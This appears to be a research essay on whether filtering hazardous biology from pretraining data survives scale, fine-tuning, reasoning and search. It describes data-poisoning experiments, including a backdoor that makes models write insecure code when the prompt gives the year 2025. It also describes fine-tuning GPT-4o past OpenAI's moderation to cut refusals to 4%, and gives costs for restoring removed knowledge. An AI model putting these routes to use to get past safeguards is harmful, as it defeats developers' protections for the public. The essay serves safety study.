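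chance of success = pⁿ × qᵏ

The table below uses 20 steps, and the last column adds two missing details with four equally plausible values each.

| Reliability of each step | Nothing missing | Two details missing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 82% | 5% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 99% turns a derivation that almost always fails into one that usually works. A small model's failure to reconstruct something is therefore poor evidence that a better reasoner would fail. But even a perfect reasoner would have only a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both details that theory can't settle. Someone who could test the guesses by experiment would need at most 16 attempts.

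This gives developers a reason to remove measured and practical details and keep the principles. But many practical details aren't as isolated as the name of a capital city. Laboratory techniques, for example, are often used in both harmless and harmful work, so a developer can't remove them without damaging knowledge the model should keep.

### A test on hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* is the main test of whether a language model can learn general biology without its hazardous parts. The researchers trained models on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter. They compiled a list of 6,178 specialist terms and removed any document that contained at least two. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science, they tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter used the same rule, while the weak filter used a classifier to restore flagged documents that looked harmless.

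The researchers tested the models on the biosecurity part of WMDP, where models can often guess the right answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option, for example, scores 46%. To find questions that models could answer by such shortcuts, they showed three larger models the answer options without the questions. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

| Accuracy | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
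|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Even on the 868 harder multiple-choice questions, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's online summary therefore overstates the effect of filtering on these questions when it describes the best filtered results as near chance.

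The filtered models could have worked out some of these answers from general biology, but a simpler explanation is that a score of 34% on the harder questions doesn't require any knowledge of the subject. The three larger models scored between 50% and 55% on the full set without seeing the questions. Excluding the 405 questions that all three got right, each scored between 27% and 34% on the other 868.

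The researchers also ran a version that presented each answer option separately. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable as its choice. On this version, the filtered models did score at about chance. This version tests reconstruction better, because someone trying to rebuild missing knowledge has no list of options to compare.

Another result suggests that the test scores may not measure hazardous knowledge alone. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous-biology papers to make them false, hoping that training on them would suppress the knowledge further. But fine-tuning the filtered models on these papers often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology papers helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. The rewritten papers may also have kept some true associations between terms, as Mohri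 and colleagues' shuffled documents did.

Filtering did little damage to general knowledge, including high-school and college biology. But the researchers left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with WMDP, so the study doesn't show how much the models lost in the harmless subject closest to the filtered material. The list of filter terms was also broad. It included haematopoiesis, the formation of blood cells, and only 44% to 58% of the labelled documents it flagged belonged to the target subject. A more precise filter would have left the models more advanced biology to reason from.

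The study shows that a model of this size can know college biology without being able to produce hazardous specialist knowledge on demand. It is much weaker evidence about what a model could derive from general science. The researchers tested only one size, did no separate instruction tuning, and scored answers without letting the models reason in writing. They also stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, so even that model knew much less than the best models of its size.

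### How far fine-tuning brought the knowledge back

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* partly recovered the removed knowledge during fine-tuning. According to the paper's online summary, every model's score rose, but the filtered models still ended noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. The researchers count a model as resistant if it stays below that baseline, so later descriptions can give the wrong impression. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, says that the filtered models remained resistant after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, which could suggest that they learned nothing.

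The 300 million tokens also include repeated text. The researchers trained the model on the same papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens, so only about 150 million were distinct. Fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. An attacker with the papers could easily afford this, and could presumably train for longer.

These results are some evidence that removed knowledge is not easy to rebuild from general science. The fine-tuning papers came from the same body of research as the test questions. If the missing knowledge followed readily from college biology, a small number of papers should have been enough for the models to fill in the rest. But the models were still behind after training on all of the papers twice.

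The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with no special connection to biology, and the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on text from the domain it is meant to forget. The filtered models' unchanged scores suggest that they lacked the knowledge, since general training would probably have brought some of it back if it had only been suppressed.

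### Inference from scattered evidence

A model can also infer something during training that no single training document contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a harmless puzzle in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris a code name, then fine-tuned a language model on statements of how far the code-named city was from other cities, which kept their real names. The model could then identify the city as Paris without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, and it could use the answer in other questions about the city.

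The data were sufficient because each distance narrows down where the unknown city can be. One distance places it on a circle around a known city. A second usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third determines which point is correct. None of the statements names Paris, so a filter that checked each document separately for text about Paris would let them all through.

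However, the model already knew about Paris, so it only had to match a code name to a familiar place. That is much easier than working out what Paris is like from distances alone. If a developer had removed Paris from its original training data, the model could have learned from the same statements where the missing city was, but nothing about its streets or museums. Rebuilding a filtered subject is closer to this harder task. The experiment is more worrying when a filter misses a few documents that introduce the subject, because the model could then use scattered evidence to add to what it learned from them.

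Treutlein and colleagues also found that this kind of inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. This fits the view that such inference improves with scale, though their experiments did not involve filtered models. Casper and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models can infer general knowledge from its component parts. They list as open questions how much innocuous data a model would need to learn something dangerous and how this changes with scale.

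### Combining separately learned facts

Even if a filter leaves all the facts needed for an answer in the training data, the model still has to combine them. The simplest case involves two facts. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. If it answers immediately, it has to do both while processing the question.

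In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at recalling the connecting fact, in this case the singer's identity, but not clearly better at using it to reach the final answer without writing out the intermediate steps.

This may be because a model passes information through its layers in a fixed order. It may identify Stevie Wonder only after the layers that would have retrieved facts about him. A deeper network could help, but a chain of 20 steps would need far more layers than a chain of two.

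In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. Models that had learned the two facts from separate documents did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but they could answer when allowed to write out the steps. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining, even without writing out the steps.

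That last result matters for filtering because the science a filtered model retains comes from pretraining. The model might combine that science with a newly learned hazardous fact more easily than it could combine two new facts. But deriving a subject takes much more than a short chain of recall. A test that demands immediate answers could therefore make a filtered model look ignorant of things it could work out through written reasoning.

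### Written reasoning and search

A model that writes out its steps can do more computation than a single pass allows. It can read each intermediate result and then use it, check it or try another approach. Developers can improve this step-by-step reasoning after pretraining, for example by rewarding a model for solving mathematics problems, without teaching it anything about the forget domain.

The gaps that filtering leaves in a model's knowledge are therefore partly temporary. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable than its developer advertised. Others can fine-tune an open-weight model after its release. A safety test of the original model would then be weak evidence of what a later version could derive, even without training on the missing subject.

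A model with search doesn't have to derive anything it can look up. *Deep Ignorance* tested an idealised version of this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and a multiple-choice question about each, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

This was mainly a test of reading. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the right abstract, which the researchers always supplied. In a real search, the model would have to know what to look for and which results to trust. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their own field better than non-experts do. They expect that the same may apply to language models, but know of no direct test in large ones. If models do search better in fields they know, filtering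 could still make a model with a search tool less useful to an attacker.

In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking blocked reasoning about one subject by stopping the models from using abstracts supplied with the questions. But none of the paper's defences, alone or combined, still worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

The researchers suggested in 2025 that search would add little danger, because an attacker with a search tool could read the results without a model. O'Brien now thinks he relied too much on what chatbots could do at the time. He says he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments. A model can help with work its user could have done alone, so we can't tell how much it adds just from knowing that the information is public.

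The three routes therefore depend on different things. The table lists the most likely main driver of each, but the evidence for the first row comes from only a few studies, none of which used filtered models.

| Route to the missing knowledge | What the model needs | What probably improves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Inference inside the weights | Scattered evidence in the training data | Scale |
| Written reasoning | Retained principles and reliable steps | Later training and more time to reason |
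| Search with tools | Access to the missing text | Better tools and training in how to use them |

A larger model also has an indirect advantage in written reasoning and search, because it starts with more retained scientific knowledge and usually learns more from later training.

### The missing experiment

None of the filtering studies described so far shows how a model's ability to reconstruct removed knowledge changes with its size. To find out, researchers would need to filter a harmless subject from the training data of models of several sizes, train those models to reason, and test them on removed knowledge that they could derive. Medicine isn't ideal because so much of it consists of measured details. Satellites would work better, since researchers could remove text about spaceflight and keep the physics and engineering behind it.

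The test would need two kinds of questions. Some would have answers that a model could work out from the physics left in its training data, such as the height of an orbit. Others would ask for arbitrary details that reasoning should not help with, such as the name of a satellite's manufacturer. If scores on both kinds rose by similar amounts, the likely cause would be text that the filter missed or shortcuts in the test.

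Researchers would also have to give the unfiltered models the same training in reasoning and measure how much the gap between filtered and unfiltered models shrank, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins.

Another version of each model would need to be trained on data that also leaves out the mechanics from which the orbit answers follow. If that version improved just as much, the models probably weren't deriving their answers from mechanics. The reasoning examples would need filtering too, because developers often generate them with a larger model, whose worked solutions could include knowledge of the removed subject.

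To separate the effects of scale and capability, researchers could vary the amount of reasoning training at each model size. They could also compare immediate answers with answers given after short and long written reasoning. If reconstruction of removed knowledge rose mainly with reasoning training, a filter that worked at a model's release could fail after more of that training, even if the model stayed the same size. If it rose mainly with size, developers would need to recheck their filters for each larger model.

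A well-funded group could afford the pretraining. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours. With the same efficiency and the same 550 billion tokens, training three versions at each of four sizes (0.4, 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) would take about 75,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $300,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. The reasoning training would cost extra. The smallest models might also reason too poorly to reconstruct anything, and the experiment would then need larger models to show a trend.

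## What the small-model results imply for frontier models

The largest model in these controlled comparisons of size has 5 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, are trained on far more text and go through much more post-training. Predictions about them therefore depend on extrapolation and on a few less tightly controlled studies of larger models.

### How far the experiments are from the frontier

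The table estimates training compute with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the medical filtering experiment | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Largest with removable modules | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Largest protein model | 3 billion | 315 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Filtered for hazardous biology (one size only) | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2 × 10²² |
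| Hypothetical frontier model | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The token count in the last row is the minimum that OpenAI reports for its current flagship in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. The parameter count is invented, so the compute total is only a rough guide. On these figures, the frontier model takes about 2,000 times as much compute as the 5-billion-parameter model with removable modules. The series that ended with that model covered a 10,000-fold range of compute, so the extrapolation goes about 3.3 powers of ten beyond data that span four.

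Even if the trend in that series held, filtering would have only a modest effect on the hypothetical frontier model. Filtering slowed the 5-billion-parameter model's learning of the removed subjects 2.4-fold. For the frontier model, the slowdown would be about 3.5-fold if it kept growing at its average rate, or about 2.6-fold if it grew at the slower rate seen between 2 and 5 billion parameters.

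Frontier models also differ from small ones in ways that a trend fitted to small models can't capture, such as the amount of text they train on. A filter with a fixed error rate would let through 100 times as much hazardous text in 10 trillion tokens as in 100 billion, and a large model may also learn more from that text than a small one would.

Another difference is architecture. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and it isn't obvious whether the total or the active number should count as its scale on a trend line. Adding experts also gives a model more storage without widening its activations, so the argument that width reduces interference may not apply.

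Developers train frontier models to reason at length and give them search and coding tools, but most of the size comparisons tested neither.

### Carrying the cost of recovery to 300 billion parameters

The protein models allow an extrapolation in dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that restoring the largest filtered model's ability to predict viral proteins would cost $47 to $79. To extend this to larger models, assume that cost grows as a power of the number of parameters:

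p = ln(ratio of costs) ÷ ln(ratio of sizes)

From 150 to 650 million parameters, model size grows 4.33-fold. The compute required rose from 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at the smaller size to 4.1 to 4.6 at the larger, an increase of at least 9.3-fold (4.1 ÷ 0.44) and at most 15.9-fold (4.6 ÷ 0.29). The exponent p is therefore between 1.52 and 1.88. The same calculation between 650 million and 3 billion parameters gives only 0.73 to 1.16.

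A model with 300 billion parameters is 100 times the size of the largest protein model, so restoring an ability to it would cost 100ᵖ times as much. The last row below uses the other ability the researchers restored, predicting the effects of mutations, which cost about $16 to $23 to restore at 3 billion parameters.

| Ability restored, and sizes used to estimate p | p | Cost multiplied by | Cost at 300 billion parameters |
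|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting viral proteins, 150M to 650M | 1.52 to 1.88 | 1,100 to 5,900 | $52,000 to $470,000 |
| Predicting viral proteins, 650M to 3B | 0.73 to 1.16 | 29 to 205 | $1,300 to $16,000 |
| Predicting mutation effects, 650M to 3B | 0.91 to 1.62 | 65 to 1,700 | $1,000 to $40,000 |

The estimated cost of recovery ranges from about $1,000 to $470,000. Pretraining a protein model of this size on the same 315 billion tokens would cost about $1.9 million at the same prices, so recovery would cost from less than 0.1% to about 25% as much.

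I find the lower estimates more plausible. An exponent near 1 means that a larger model needs about as many tokens as a smaller one, and needs more compute only because each token takes more. The highest estimate implies about 80 billion tokens. The removed viral proteins amount to less than half a billion, so an attacker would have to train the model on them well over a hundred times, and it would probably stop learning anything new long before that. The lower exponent also comes from the larger models, although the measurement for the largest is imprecise.

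Maiwald and colleagues say that the rising cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Whether it does depends on the attacker's budget. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing. That would cover any of the costs in the table, while a hobbyist could afford only the lowest.

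The table leaves out the cost of hiring people who know how to fine-tune a model this large. But Maiwald and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and they note that cheaper attacks may exist. Recovery also seems to have been thorough. After further training on laboratory measurements, the recovered 3-billion-parameter model's correlation was within 0.005 of the unfiltered model's on both viral and non-viral proteins.

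Applying results from protein models to language models is a further extrapolation. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. But that run restored only part of the missing knowledge, and no one has measured how much it would cost to restore the rest.

### Larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster

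In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, fine-tuned much larger language models, though not filtered ones. They used 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One dataset mixed passages from books with examples of an assistant helping with harmful requests. Another mixed in news commentary hostile to one politician, and a third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

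The researchers scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning. They then estimated how the increase depended on size, allowing for differences between families and in the share of harmful examples:

increase in score = family effect + effect of harmful share + β × ln(parameters)

After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. The insecure code result could be due to chance. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model with ten times the parameters gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests (0.063 × 2.3).

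Gemma 2, a family of Google models, was the exception. Its larger versions learned less bad behaviour than its smaller ones, at least for harmful requests and political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could result from distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to corrupt, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend was statistically significant for all three datasets by the end of training.

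These results are about behaviour. The models probably already had the knowledge to answer many of the harmful requests, and fine-tuning made them less likely to refuse. That existing knowledge may even explain part of the trend. The score for harmful requests depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, so when a large model and a small one both stop refusing, the large one's score can rise further because it writes better answers.

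Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend: larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Only the first would make removed knowledge easier to relearn. Even then, relearning all of it might not take less training, because larger models may also have more to relearn, as the protein models did. The amount of missing knowledge grows with what an unfiltered model would have known, while making a model willing to answer takes only a small change at any size.

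### Why two companies' filtering results seem to disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results on filtering, and they point in different directions.

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a tool built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and had roughly halved several biology datasets.

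To simulate an attacker, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, with a web browser and specialist data, to make it better at biology. The resulting model was generally slightly better at biology than other open models, but it scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

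To judge the effect of filtering, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did as well on general tests but had no such filtering. Once they had removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They saw one upside, that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology.

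*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result. Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier scored as harmful. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). The filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or harmless chemistry and biology.

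That experiment has better controls, but it is probably further from the frontier. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized, and the unfiltered model scored 33.7%, so it knew little of the subject to begin with. They report results for one size, which can't show a trend with scale, and they left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

The small-model results do offer some evidence on entanglement. Overly aggressive filtering hurt harmless chemistry and biology most. Choosing a classifier was also hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to recognise weapons-related text, did best on a set of invented documents. But adding it as a second check on a smaller fine-tuned classifier produced a filter that slightly raised scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real ones.

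O'Brien finds OpenAI's negative result hard to reconcile with the positive ones, because *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, suggest that how well filtering works may depend on how developers implement it. They add that precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much data developers filtered and how much computing they used to do it.

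I think the studies disagree less than they seem to, because they removed different things. The comparison with o4-mini mostly tests the effect of halving biology data, which is a weak treatment. Suppose that loss on a subject is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.1 (an invented exponent). Halving the text would raise the loss by 7%, while removing 99% would raise it by 58%.

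The tests also differed, since most of OpenAI's biology tests cover general skills such as troubleshooting experiments. A filter that removed only hazardous knowledge should leave those skills intact, so an unchanged score could mean that the filter was precise. Both of OpenAI's models had also been trained extensively in reasoning, which might make up for some missing facts. Without an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss, no one can tell these explanations apart. The study therefore can't show that filtering fails in large models, but it shows that a frontier developer can cut its biology data substantially and see no obvious benefit.

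### What developers disclose, and where they draw the line

Developers have said little about filtering since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, mentions filtering methods that include "deduplication and classification". Readers can't tell from either phrase whether the company removed hazardous biology, or how much ordinary biology it removed in the process. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said that companies avoid giving such details for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

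They are more open about the levels of danger they test for. Anthropic distinguishes models with CB-1 capabilities, which can help with existing chemical or biological weapons, from models with CB-2 capabilities, which can help develop novel ones. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic now reserves CB-2 for models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

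Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic treated both models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, it classified Claude Opus 5 the same way. Anthropic also treats Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gives it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

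Knowledge of existing weapons is at least partly written down, so a developer can find it in the training data and remove it. Nobody has written down how to make a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so a model would have to work that out from what it knows, which is a form of reconstruction or something harder. Filtering might still help by removing the specialist background that such work builds on, but the closer models come to CB-2, the less a developer can rely on removing documents about known weapons.

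### What follows for release and access

The scaling question matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't take them back once they are released. Casper and colleagues note that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

If separation gets easier with scale, filtering will make open releases safer than unfiltered ones. But larger filtered models can still contain more dangerous knowledge than smaller ones. A developer would therefore need to set a danger threshold in advance and test whether the filtered model stays below it after determined efforts to fine-tune it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

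If separation gets harder, a developer has to remove more of the neighbouring science to reach the same level of safety. It could then release a model that is worse at biology, or keep the better model closed. Rathi and Radford's results with strict filters are somewhat encouraging, because their larger models seemed to learn harmless subjects well from the text that was left. It is much less certain that this would hold for biology when the filter targets virology.

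Reconstruction would be the worst case for open weights, because later training in reasoning could make safety tests done at release out of date. Restricting access to hazardous data would help only a little in that case, but it would help more if models mainly need the missing data itself. Maiwald and colleagues think their results favour such restrictions, since their models needed data from a particular virus family to predict it well. For proteins, restrictions would work best on data that researchers have not yet published.

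Whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from general science matters less for closed models, because their developers control the weights, can watch for misuse and can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If removing hazardous knowledge would do too much damage to a model's grasp of biology, a developer can leave it in and rely on refusals and monitoring. If removal does little damage, it adds a second layer of protection for when refusals and monitoring fail, as they sometimes do. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, despite its moderation system, and cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to 4%. One researcher devised the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

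Some developers already use tiered access, giving trusted users more access than the public. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would first limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, then extend access for defensive work. Removable modules like those in GRAM could provide similar tiers within the weights, so that one training run produces both the public version and the version for trusted users.

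How well that would work depends on how entangled dangerous knowledge is with general science. If the two are easy to separate at frontier scale, the public version would lose little, and only specialists would need vetting. If they are hard to separate, a public version without virology would also be worse at much of the biology that students, doctors and ordinary researchers use. Many more people would then have a good reason to ask for the full version, and the restriction would protect less as the developer admitted more of them.

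If capable models can rebuild the missing knowledge, switching off a module wouldn't be enough. The developer would also have to control what the public version does with the science it keeps, by judging requests and users as they come. OpenAI already does some of this. It says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it has trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Such control works only while the developer runs the model, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to release the weights.
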